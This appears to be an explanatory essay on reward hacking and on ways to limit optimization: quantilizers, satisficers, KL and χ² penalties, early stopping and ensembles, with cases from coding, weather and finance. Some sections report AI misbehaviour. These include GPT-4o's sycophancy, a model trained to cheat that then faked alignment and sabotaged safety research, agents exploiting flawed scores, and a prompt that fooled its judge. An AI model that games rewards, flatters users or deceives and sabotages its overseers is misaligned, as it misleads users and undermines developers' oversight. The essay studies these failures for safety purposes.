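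### Reward hacking in frontier training

Developers of the most capable AI systems now look for these failures before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), for example, describes safety evaluations that include investigations of reward hacking. But finding that a model hacks its reward does not show that training made it worse overall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking broadly enough to include a model that bypasses the intended objective on some tasks but is still better than it was before training. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition excludes such a model.

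On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was too sycophantic, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and returned to the default, an earlier version of the model.

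The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before release, but the company went ahead because users in trials rated it positively. The trials provided fresh data, but they measured immediate approval, so they had much the same flaw as the reward.

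OpenAI's decision shows that it considered the updated model worse than its predecessor, but not how much worse. The predecessor was also heavily trained, so the case is evidence against one additional round of optimization, not against training on human feedback in general.

In a second case, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic uses in its own training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways nobody had trained it to. In tests, it pretended to share its developers' aims in half of its responses and sabotaged safety research 12% of the time.

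The model therefore ended up less safe than it started. This doesn't show that it also became a worse programmer, because a model can cheat on some tasks while improving on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues had given the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so their experiment shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

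## Where does heavy optimization win?

Heavy optimization wins most clearly when a search can easily try many options and a reliable check separates the good ones from the bad. Computer-checked mathematics is the best example. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so failed attempts take computing time but cannot make a false proof pass. The main remaining risk is that someone states the theorem incorrectly. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with Lean proofs, after people had translated the problems into Lean. Later systems have done much better.

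Weather forecasting is noisier, but forecasters have decades of measurements, and the physical laws behind the weather don't change. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather data and beat the leading European physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, another DeepMind model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Both models beat sophisticated forecasts, which is more impressive than beating a simple default. However, GraphCast's training data came partly from a physics model, which filled the gaps between measurements.

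### Making programs faster

A direct comparison with a default comes from software. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave 16 AI coding agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs. The score for each program is the share of running time saved,

score = 1 − (new running time) / (old running time),

or zero if the new version is slower or gives wrong results. Doubling a program's speed therefore earns 50%.

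The default was to leave the code unchanged and apply standard settings, such as the compiler's highest optimization level. It scored 3.85% on average and made only one program more than 1.25 times faster. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 51% over three runs. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 67% in its single run and made all 32 programs at least 1.25 times faster.

Overfitting and noise explain little of this gap. The agents could test their programs on a few public inputs, but the final score also used private inputs, which were often larger. When Liu and colleagues scored GPT-6 Astra's finished programs again, its overall score typically moved by about 1.5 points. But some of the largest gains may be specific to the test. GPT-6 Astra made one program about 30 times faster, but that program's equations allow a shortcut that other workloads may not.

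Search also helps because changes to a program interact. In a quantum-computing simulation, one change made the program 1.01 times faster by itself and more than 6 times faster once another change was in place. Someone who tested each change separately would have discarded the first one.

Engineers can sometimes create the conditions that optimization needs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write fast programs, but simply rewarding short running times barely helped. The original tests took 0.09 seconds on average, so small timing disturbances could decide the reward. When the researchers reran unchanged programs on the training machines, the programs' rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points.

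Chambon and colleagues then built larger tests, timed them on separate machines and redesigned the reward. After this training, 50% of one model's programs were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution, compared with 31% after training for correctness alone. They also adapted the training method, so the reduction in noise does not explain the whole gain. But training on problems whose solutions all took about the same time cut the score on a stricter speed standard by 44%, which suggests that the training needed problems whose solutions differed measurably in speed.

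### The bitter lesson

The best-known general argument for heavy optimization is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the AI researcher Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into AI systems, made quick progress and then stalled. The breakthroughs eventually came from search and learning, two general methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

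In 1997, a computer using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. About 20 years later, computers beat top Go players by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

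The losing systems in these examples were elaborate and designed by experts, so the examples do not show that optimization beats simple defaults. Sutton describes the winning approach to chess as the simpler one. An investor who splits money equally can accept the bitter lesson without contradiction, because equal weighting involves very little expert design.

The lesson also applies best where a lack of computation limits progress. A faster computer can produce more games of Go but not more months of stock returns. Sutton chose his examples in hindsight, all of them successes, and did not count the fields where more computation failed to help.

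### Double descent

Double descent is a counterexample to a common argument for simple rules, that every extra fitted quantity makes predictions worse unless it captures something real. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues trained models to recognize handwritten digits from 10,000 examples. Each model computed random features from the image and fitted a weight to each one.

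As the number of features grew, the error on new digits first fell and then rose, as the usual account of overfitting predicts. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough weights to fit every training example exactly and was useless on new digits. With still more features, the error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum.

At the peak, there is typically only one exact fit, and it may need very large weights to pass through every noisy point. With more features, there are many exact fits, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights, which tends to be smoother. In an example from Belkin and colleagues with ten data points, the overall size of the weights was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model produced the smoother curve.

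*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces double descent with simple linear models, so the effect is not unique to neural networks. It is also compatible with the bias-variance formula, since variance can rise until the model fits the data exactly and then fall (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The same work notes that larger models do not always generalize better.

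The number of fitted quantities is therefore a poor measure of optimization pressure when the method favours small weights. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, use an effective number instead:

effective number = 1 + Σ dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + z),

where z is the penalty on large weights and dⱼ² measures how much the features vary in direction j. If z is huge, a model with 1,000 features has an effective number close to 1 and simply predicts the average.

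### When does the second descent beat the average?

Trevor Hastie and colleagues worked out the error exactly for a simple case with uncorrelated features and no penalty. With γ features per data point, where γ is above 1,

expected error = σ² + s² · (1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and s² is the variance of the predictable part. The last term is very large when γ is just above 1 and shrinks as γ grows, which produces the peak and the second descent.

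Always predicting the average has an error of about σ² + s². The large model beats it only if

s²/σ² > γ / (γ − 1),

so the predictable part must vary more than the noise. Handwritten digits easily satisfy such a condition, while monthly stock returns are almost entirely noise. As γ grows without limit, the large model's error approaches that of the average, because its weights shrink toward zero. Real features are usually correlated, which can make the condition less strict, but the example shows that a second descent may lead only back to the default.

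### Predicting the stock market with 12,000 features

Stock returns are a hard test for large models because the returns are noisy and the data are scarce. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) proved that, under their assumptions, performance keeps improving as the number of parameters grows beyond the number of data points. They then turned 15 standard predictors, such as interest rates and dividend yields, into as many as 12,000 random features and fitted the weights to as little as 12 months of data. Each month's forecast determined how much to invest in the US stock market.

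Kelly and colleagues report that this raised the yearly Sharpe ratio by about 0.47 over buying and holding the market, even though most of the forecasts had larger squared errors than a constant forecast. Both results can hold because a forecast that exaggerates the size of returns can still be profitable if it gets the direction right often enough.

*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) explains the profits differently. With far more features than months, the forecast is a weighted average of the past 12 returns, with more weight on months when the predictors were similar to today's. Predictors change slowly, so the most recent months are usually the most similar, and they are even more similar when the predictors are calm. The model therefore buys more after recent gains, especially in calm periods, whether or not the data contain evidence that this is profitable.

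A short formula does much the same:

forecast ∝ (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + r₁₂) / v,

where r₁ is the latest monthly return, r₁₂ the oldest, and v the average variance of the predictors. Nagel compared the strategies by their information ratio, which is like a Sharpe ratio but counts only returns that exposure to the market does not explain. The formula scored 0.39 and the 12,000-feature model 0.26.

Nagel also changed the data to test whether the model would adapt. When he altered the returns so that gains tended to reverse, the model still traded as if they would continue, and its information ratio fell to −0.19. When he randomly flipped the direction of the predictors' surprise movements, which destroyed much of their information, the ratio stayed at 0.23. A model that had learned from the predictors should have done much worse.

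Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using an even simpler benchmark, the average return over the past 12 months. They added a constant term, which the original model lacked. The table shows yearly Sharpe ratios for the version with no penalty on large weights.

| Period | 12,000-feature model | Past 12-month average | Holding the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
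| 1975–2020 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that forecasts with a large penalty had a 97.5% correlation with the 12-month average. When they used past data to set the penalty, the method selected the largest available value in 48% of months.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that such criticisms have "little bearing" on the original theory or results. In their favour, a failed forecast does not prove that returns are unpredictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) tries to estimate a lower bound on the true predictability of returns, beyond what a model can learn from limited data. But an investor can use only what the model has learned. Nagel does not reject complex models in general, though his experiments are strong evidence that the model learned little from 12 months of data.

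Large models look better when they compare many stocks instead of timing the whole market, because each month then provides thousands of returns. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, Afsharhajari and Li (2026) searched 432 million candidate factors using 180 months of data. A portfolio that used at most 180 of the factors had a Sharpe ratio of 3.59, compared with 3.53 for one that used them all. The selective method did worse when there were fewer candidates. Trading costs would probably reduce both ratios considerably.

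One way to tell the two uses apart is to check whether more data improves the model. Nagel notes that a similar model of many stocks did much better with 360 months of data than with 12, which suggests that it was learning. But the market-timing model did better with 12 months than with longer periods.

### Five properties of the domains

The table rates domains on five properties that should favour optimization, with one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly". A domain has ample data if it has many data points for each fitted quantity. The score being optimized is close to the goal if raising it usually achieves what people want.

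| Domain | Ample data | Little noise | Stable over time | No adapting opponents | Score close to goal | Points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 | Optimization |
| Program speed-ups | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 | Optimization |
| Weather | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | 4.5 | Optimization |
| Go | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 | Optimization, except against trained attackers |
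| Blood-pressure targets | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | 4 | Optimization |
| Glucose targets in intensive care | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | 4 | Default |
| Clinical prediction from tables | partly | no | partly | yes | partly | 2.5 | Tie |
| Pooling economists' forecasts | no | no | partly | yes | yes | 2.5 | Default or tie |
| Comparing many stocks | partly | no | no | no | yes | 1.5 | Optimization, on past data |
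| Stock funds | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 | Default |
| Timing the stock market | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 | Default |

Optimization won in five of the six domains with at least 4 points and in only one of the five with fewer. But the table was drawn up after the results were known, so it describes this pattern without testing it. Several ratings are debatable and could easily be settled to fit the pattern. Fitting a weight to each property would make the result even less reliable, because 11 domains provide only about two cases per weight, far below the 15 or 20 that Dawes recommended.

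Of the cases that don't fit the table, the two treatment targets are the most instructive because they have the same ratings but opposite results. The table doesn't rate how much harm a small overshoot does, and that harm was probably the clearest warning about the glucose target.

Adding up points can mislead, as in Go. Four favourable properties made KataGo superhuman against ordinary opponents, but they did not protect it once someone trained an attacker to find its mistakes. In comparing many stocks, heavy optimization does better than its points would imply, because the ratings do not capture how some of the noise cancels across thousands of stocks. The advantage may be smaller in real trading.

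Changing one property within a domain gives more direct evidence than the table for the roles of data and noise, because the task stays largely the same. Learned forecast weights became competitive when methods could draw on thousands of past series, and game-playing agents did better on new levels after training on more levels. Chambon and colleagues' models wrote faster programs after program timing became reliable, although other parts of the training changed too.

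## How can optimization be limited, and what is guaranteed?

Designers can limit optimization by keeping a policy close to a default, stopping the search early, or penalizing options with the least trustworthy scores. Several of these methods have proven guarantees. Most guarantee that harm will not exceed some multiple of what the default would cause, and the rest require the designer to know how inaccurate the score is.

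### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The agent then follows three steps:

1. Rank the actions by score.
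2. Go down the ranking until the actions have a total base probability of q.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The third step divides the base probability of each remaining action by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let π₀ be the base distribution, π the quantilizer and c(a) the harm an action does, which is never negative. Then

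Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ [π₀(a)/q]·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ π₀(a)·c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. No other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected score. A policy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. Within this limit, a policy maximizes its expected score by making the top-scoring actions 1/q times as likely, as a quantilizer does.

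Suppose one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution is disastrous and q is 0.01. Each choice then has at most a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, so over 10,000 choices the expected number of disasters could be as high as one. If the disastrous action always ranks in the top 1% and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one disaster over those 10,000 choices is 63%, compared with 1% for the base distribution. Keeping the bound at the base level would require setting q to 1, which means not optimizing at all.

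Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it returns any given output at most n times as often as the base model does. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer's picks rank slightly higher by score, at the 99.5th percentile on average, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100.

### Testing quantilizers

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true objective into a score that the agent can see and a hidden part that it cannot. People demonstrate the task, and the hidden part of their demonstrations averages at least −k. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

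(average score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

Suppose k is 1 and the demonstrations score 10 on average, with the top 10% averaging 30 and the top 1% averaging 50. The guaranteed value is 9 for imitating everyone, 20 for q = 0.1 and −50 for q = 0.01, so moderate optimization has the best guarantee here.

The guarantee weakens if actions can also have hidden benefits. These benefits may have offset hidden harms in the demonstrations, and the quantilizer could keep the harms but lose the benefits. If a hidden benefit can be as large as 1, the guarantee for q = 0.1 falls from 20 to 11. If hidden benefits and harms have no limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

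Carey also compared quantilizers with reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. A car that had to reach a finish line earned points for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning exploited all three flaws. The quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better on the true objective in every task.

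The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. On the hopping task, imitating the top 1% of demonstrations worked substantially better than imitating all of them, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Lack of data may be one reason, since the top 10% of the pinball demonstrations was only 38 games and the player had to learn from screen images. The successful hopping policy also had about 38 demonstrations, but it needed a much smaller network.

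### Unsafe defaults, long sequences and lost performance

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If people's ordinary actions cause a disaster once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one as often as once in 10 times and still be within the bound. MIRI also mentions that some ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad results. Such actions create the problem of offsetting benefits and harms in Carey's analysis.

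Long sequences of actions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and wants a high total, the base policy picks both uniformly at random, and q = 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each number separately, both come from the top eighth, which happens only one time in 64 under the base policy. Harm that depends on the combination can therefore rise 64-fold. Quantilizing the pair as a whole keeps the limit at eightfold, but the average total falls from 1.88 to 1.67.

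Taylor gives a more extreme example in which a program buys or sells one share every minute. Each option is equally likely under the base, so no single choice can become more than twice as likely. But if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as code, a million trades can encode a dangerous program. Quantilizing the whole sequence would prevent this, but the agent would have to search over entire sequences, and good long plans may be extremely rare under the base.

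The rarity of solutions is also a problem for difficult single tasks. If people would find a solution once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of around one in a trillion to find it reliably, and the bound then allows a trillion times the base level of harm. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Satisficing

A simpler proposal is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected value reaches a set threshold. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this design offers little safety if the agent can modify itself. A maximizer with the same goal achieves at least as much expected value, so becoming one is an easy way to reach the threshold.

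A reply to Armstrong's post gives an example of a satisficer that reaches its threshold by becoming a maximizer before a coin toss. The satisficer is on a game show, and its threshold is an expected nine paperclips. If it loses the toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can take nine or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so its expected prize would be 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would refuse them, so its expected prize would be 9, which meets the threshold.

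Other replies note that the result depends on how a satisficer is defined. An agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without modifying itself. An agent that sees no value in a tenth paperclip also has no reason to change. But Armstrong notes that this agent is already a maximizer with a capped goal, and it might count its nine paperclips obsessively to be sure of them. A satisficer already above its threshold doesn't need to change, but its rule allows it to.

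A satisficer's more serious weakness is that its rule doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes, so it could build a maximizing helper that keeps running after the threshold is reached. A quantilizer could do this too, but the probability is at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution.

*Aspiration Based Non Maximizing AI Agent Designs* describes agents that aim for an expected value equal to a target, rather than at or above it. This removes the incentive to exceed the target but does not by itself rule out extreme actions. For example, an agent with a target of 9 could meet it with an even gamble between 0 and 18.

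### Setting the limit from uncertainty about the goal

Taylor showed in *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) that the policy with the best worst case is a quantilizer when the designer knows only that the score does not overestimate true value by much on average over the base distribution. The quantilizer should act only if its guaranteed value is better than that of doing nothing.

Jeremy Gillen's 2023 proposal for "soft optimization", one of many listed in LessWrong's *Mild Optimization*, develops this idea. The agent learns a probability distribution over possible goals from examples of human behaviour. Fresh examples then give an upper limit, B, on the distribution's average error in predicting the true goal over ordinary policies. If a policy makes nothing more than 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary policies, its average error is at most about B/q. The agent chooses the policy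 that does best under the worst goal consistent with this limit. The result is often a quantilizer, and the agent optimizes harder as its knowledge of the goal improves.

One reply was that almost every method of restraining a policy is optimal for some worst-case problem, so what matters is whether that worst case is the one designers care about. Another was that the method limits the damage from a wrong goal but does not eliminate it, which Gillen accepted. Commenters also raised the problem of long plans in which each step is ordinary.

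The tightness of the limit B also matters. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of 16% for an image classifier whose actual error rate was about 1.8%. An agent that relied on a bound this loose would optimize far less than it safely could. Fresh examples give tighter limits, but people have to label them correctly, and human values are much harder to label than images.

### KL penalties

Developers of language models usually limit optimization by subtracting a penalty from the score, β times the KL divergence from the base model. The policy that maximizes the result is

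π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β),

where r is the score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the average score then rises by exactly β times the sum of the two KL divergences, from the base to the new policy and back. It also shows how to calculate the gain from the base model's outputs before any training. In its tests, best-of-n came close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence.

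The average true reward R changes by a similar formula,

Cov(R, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β),

where both the covariance (how far two quantities vary together) and the average are over the base model's outputs. With a strong penalty, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the true reward rises whenever it correlates positively with the score. With a weak penalty, the few highest-scoring outputs dominate, and the correlation among typical outputs no longer matters.

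Suppose half of a model's answers are bad, with a score and true value of 0. Nearly all the others are good, with a score and true value of 1, but one answer in 1,000 exploits the scoring and gets a score of 4 despite a true value of −1.

| Penalty β | Exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | −0.99 |

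Halving the penalty from 1 to 0.5 drops the model's result from nearly the best possible to well below its default. A quantilizer that keeps the top half of the answers would average 0.996, because exploits could become at most twice as common. The example favours the quantilizer, since every good answer scores higher than every bad one.

KL divergence is a weak limit on rare disasters. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 from its base and takes the one-in-a-million disastrous action at most 0.01% of the time. Other policies with the same KL divergence take it as much as 38% of the time. A stricter measure is the chi-squared divergence,

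χ² = Σ π(a) · [π(a)/π₀(a)] − 1,

which grows much faster when a policy favours very unlikely actions. It is 99 for the same quantilizer, and a policy at that distance can take the disastrous action at most 1% of the time.

### Penalties on the states a policy visits

A small change in each action can lead to very different situations over time. In a diabetes care simulator studied by Laidlaw and colleagues, the score gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the χ² divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations and actions.

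They prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let r now be the correlation between the score and the true reward under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ [score gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

The score is partly true reward and partly an unrelated error, and χ² limits how far a policy can raise the average error. If r is 0.8, a score gain of 1.8 at a χ² of 4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.75. If further training raises the score gain to 2.2 and χ² to 16, the guaranteed minimum drops to −0.25, so an improvement is no longer certain. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in tasks with many steps, almost none of the penalties based only on actions can give such a guarantee.

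The table shows the true rewards in their tests, where higher is better. Traffic and diabetes rewards are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Diabetes care | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
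| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |

Without a penalty, optimization lost to the default in all five tasks. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage but hardly improved on the default in the pandemic and diabetes tasks. For language models that answer a single question, penalizing actions and penalizing situations are equivalent, and the difference between 16.8 and 16.9 is too small to favour χ².

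These results are somewhat optimistic for every kind of penalty, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward cannot choose the strength this way. But the penalties on situations also worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess at the strength would do less harm.

Training an agent to optimize only for near-term reward is another way to prevent harm that builds up over many steps. *MONA* (2025) combines this short-sighted optimization with approval from an overseer who considers the longer term, so the agent has less reason to set up an exploit that would raise its reward only later.

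### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop training. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The score and the true reward are both linear in these frequencies, so each has a direction, with an angle between them.

Training at first moves the policy straight in the direction of the score. When it reaches the limit of what is possible, it has to turn and move along the boundary, and the score rises more slowly. If the policy now moves at an angle φ to the score, and the true reward may be up to an angle θ away from the score, the true reward could start to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The rule is therefore to stop when

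(rise in score per unit of movement) / (fastest possible rise) < sin θ.

Training stops once the score rises at less than half of its fastest rate if θ is 30 degrees, or less than 87% of that rate if θ is 60 degrees.

In 30,400 tests on small artificial problems, ordinary training raised the true reward and then lowered it in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these declines. But it stops training as soon as any possible true reward could fall, even though most would still rise, and it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type of problem. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on θ, and may not prevent the decline if the designer's limit is too low.

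A designer who can measure the true reward on some examples can look for the turning point directly. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune uses such examples to choose the number of answers in best-of-n, and it found the turning point in their tests. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n that usually, but not always, picks the highest-scoring answer. These searches are simple when the true reward has a single turning point.

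### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Designers can also try to make the score harder to exploit. An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. If m models have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Averaging ten reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 10% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that good ensembles reduce reward hacking, but that the hacking persists when the models share errors. Reward models trained on the same human judgments are likely to share some errors.

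Pessimistic scoring subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so its error indicates how far to distrust the score. Yu, Wu and Block argue that limits on the whole distribution of answers are too conservative, because such limits penalize all unusual answers equally.

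The method was tested on a model with 3 billion parameters, using up to 512 answers per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Reward model, best number of answers | Reward model, 512 answers | Reward model with penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
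| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline in every test. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the score and picking the most typical answer worked better. Those results are better evidence against relying on this reward model than for correcting it. Yu and colleagues also prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n, but only in a simplified setting with linear rewards.

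### Which methods address which causes?

If noise is the only problem, limiting optimization mostly means choosing worse options. In the earlier example of 100 equally noisy options, where the noise is as large as the true differences, the best-looking option is worth 1.77 on average, while a random pick from the top ten is worth about 1.2. Shrinkage corrects the forecast without losing any of that extra value, and an ensemble helps by reducing the noise.

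Pessimistic scoring is better suited to uneven noise, but only if the penalty is large enough. In the earlier example, the best carefully measured option had an estimate of 3.2, with noise of 1, and the best roughly measured one had 11.5, with noise of 5. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 1.2 and 1.5, so the rough option still wins. Subtracting three leaves 0.2 and −3.5, so the careful option wins.

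Quantilizers, penalties on distance from the default and early stopping are mainly remedies for a wrong proxy. They all assume that the score is a better guide near the default than far from it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cautions that distance alone does not determine risk, because an exploit can lie close to the default and a distant policy can be harmless. Limits on the size of a change are even less reliable. In one case Wahi describes, a revised prompt copied the vocabulary preferred by the model that judged it. This raised its pass rate on one measure from 23% to 80%, but the prompt was no more precise at finding defects.

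Opponents who adapt are harder to guard against, because they can change the relationship between score and value after the designer has measured it. A quantilizer still offers some protection if its base is hard to exploit. In the rock-paper-scissors example, playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third is a quantilizer with q = 1/2, whose base plays all three moves equally often. Against any opponent, this strategy loses at most twice as often as its base would. But staying close to KataGo's usual play would not have protected it from the ring attack, because that play was exploitable.

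A similar problem arises when designers repair a flawed score and resume training. Wahi points out that the policy then adapts to the repaired score, so a limit chosen for the old score may no longer be suitable.

### The case against limits

The most obvious objection to limits is that they give up benefits. The early-stopping rule lost up to 44% of the reward on average, and most of Carey's quantilizers did no better than imitation. MIRI acknowledges that agents that avoid extraordinary strategies reduce the benefits of advanced AI as well as its risks. When results can be checked reliably, as with computer-checked proofs, limiting the search would lose discoveries without making the accepted proofs any safer.

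Competition also makes limits hard to keep. One reply to Gillen was that a little more optimization will always be tempting, and that developers may notice only afterwards that they have gone too far. In the exploitable-score example, a developer who halves β from 1 to 0.5 raises the average score from 0.8 to 2.2 but lowers the true value of the answers from 0.68 to 0.10, and customers who see only the score will prefer the worse product.

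Others argue that the real remedy is a better objective, and results from the pandemic simulator support this view. Training on the true reward improved on the default by 9.6 points, while the best penalty Laidlaw and colleagues tried, a KL penalty on situations alone, improved on it by only 2.0. In the traffic and diabetes tasks, however, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

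A perfect objective is rarely available. Yu and colleagues argue that designers can collect examples of good answers but cannot list every way of gaming a score. Improving the objective still helps, because the limit can be weaker when the score is more accurate. In Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, raising the correlation between score and true reward from 0.8 to 0.95 roughly halves the weight on distance, from 0.60 to 0.31.
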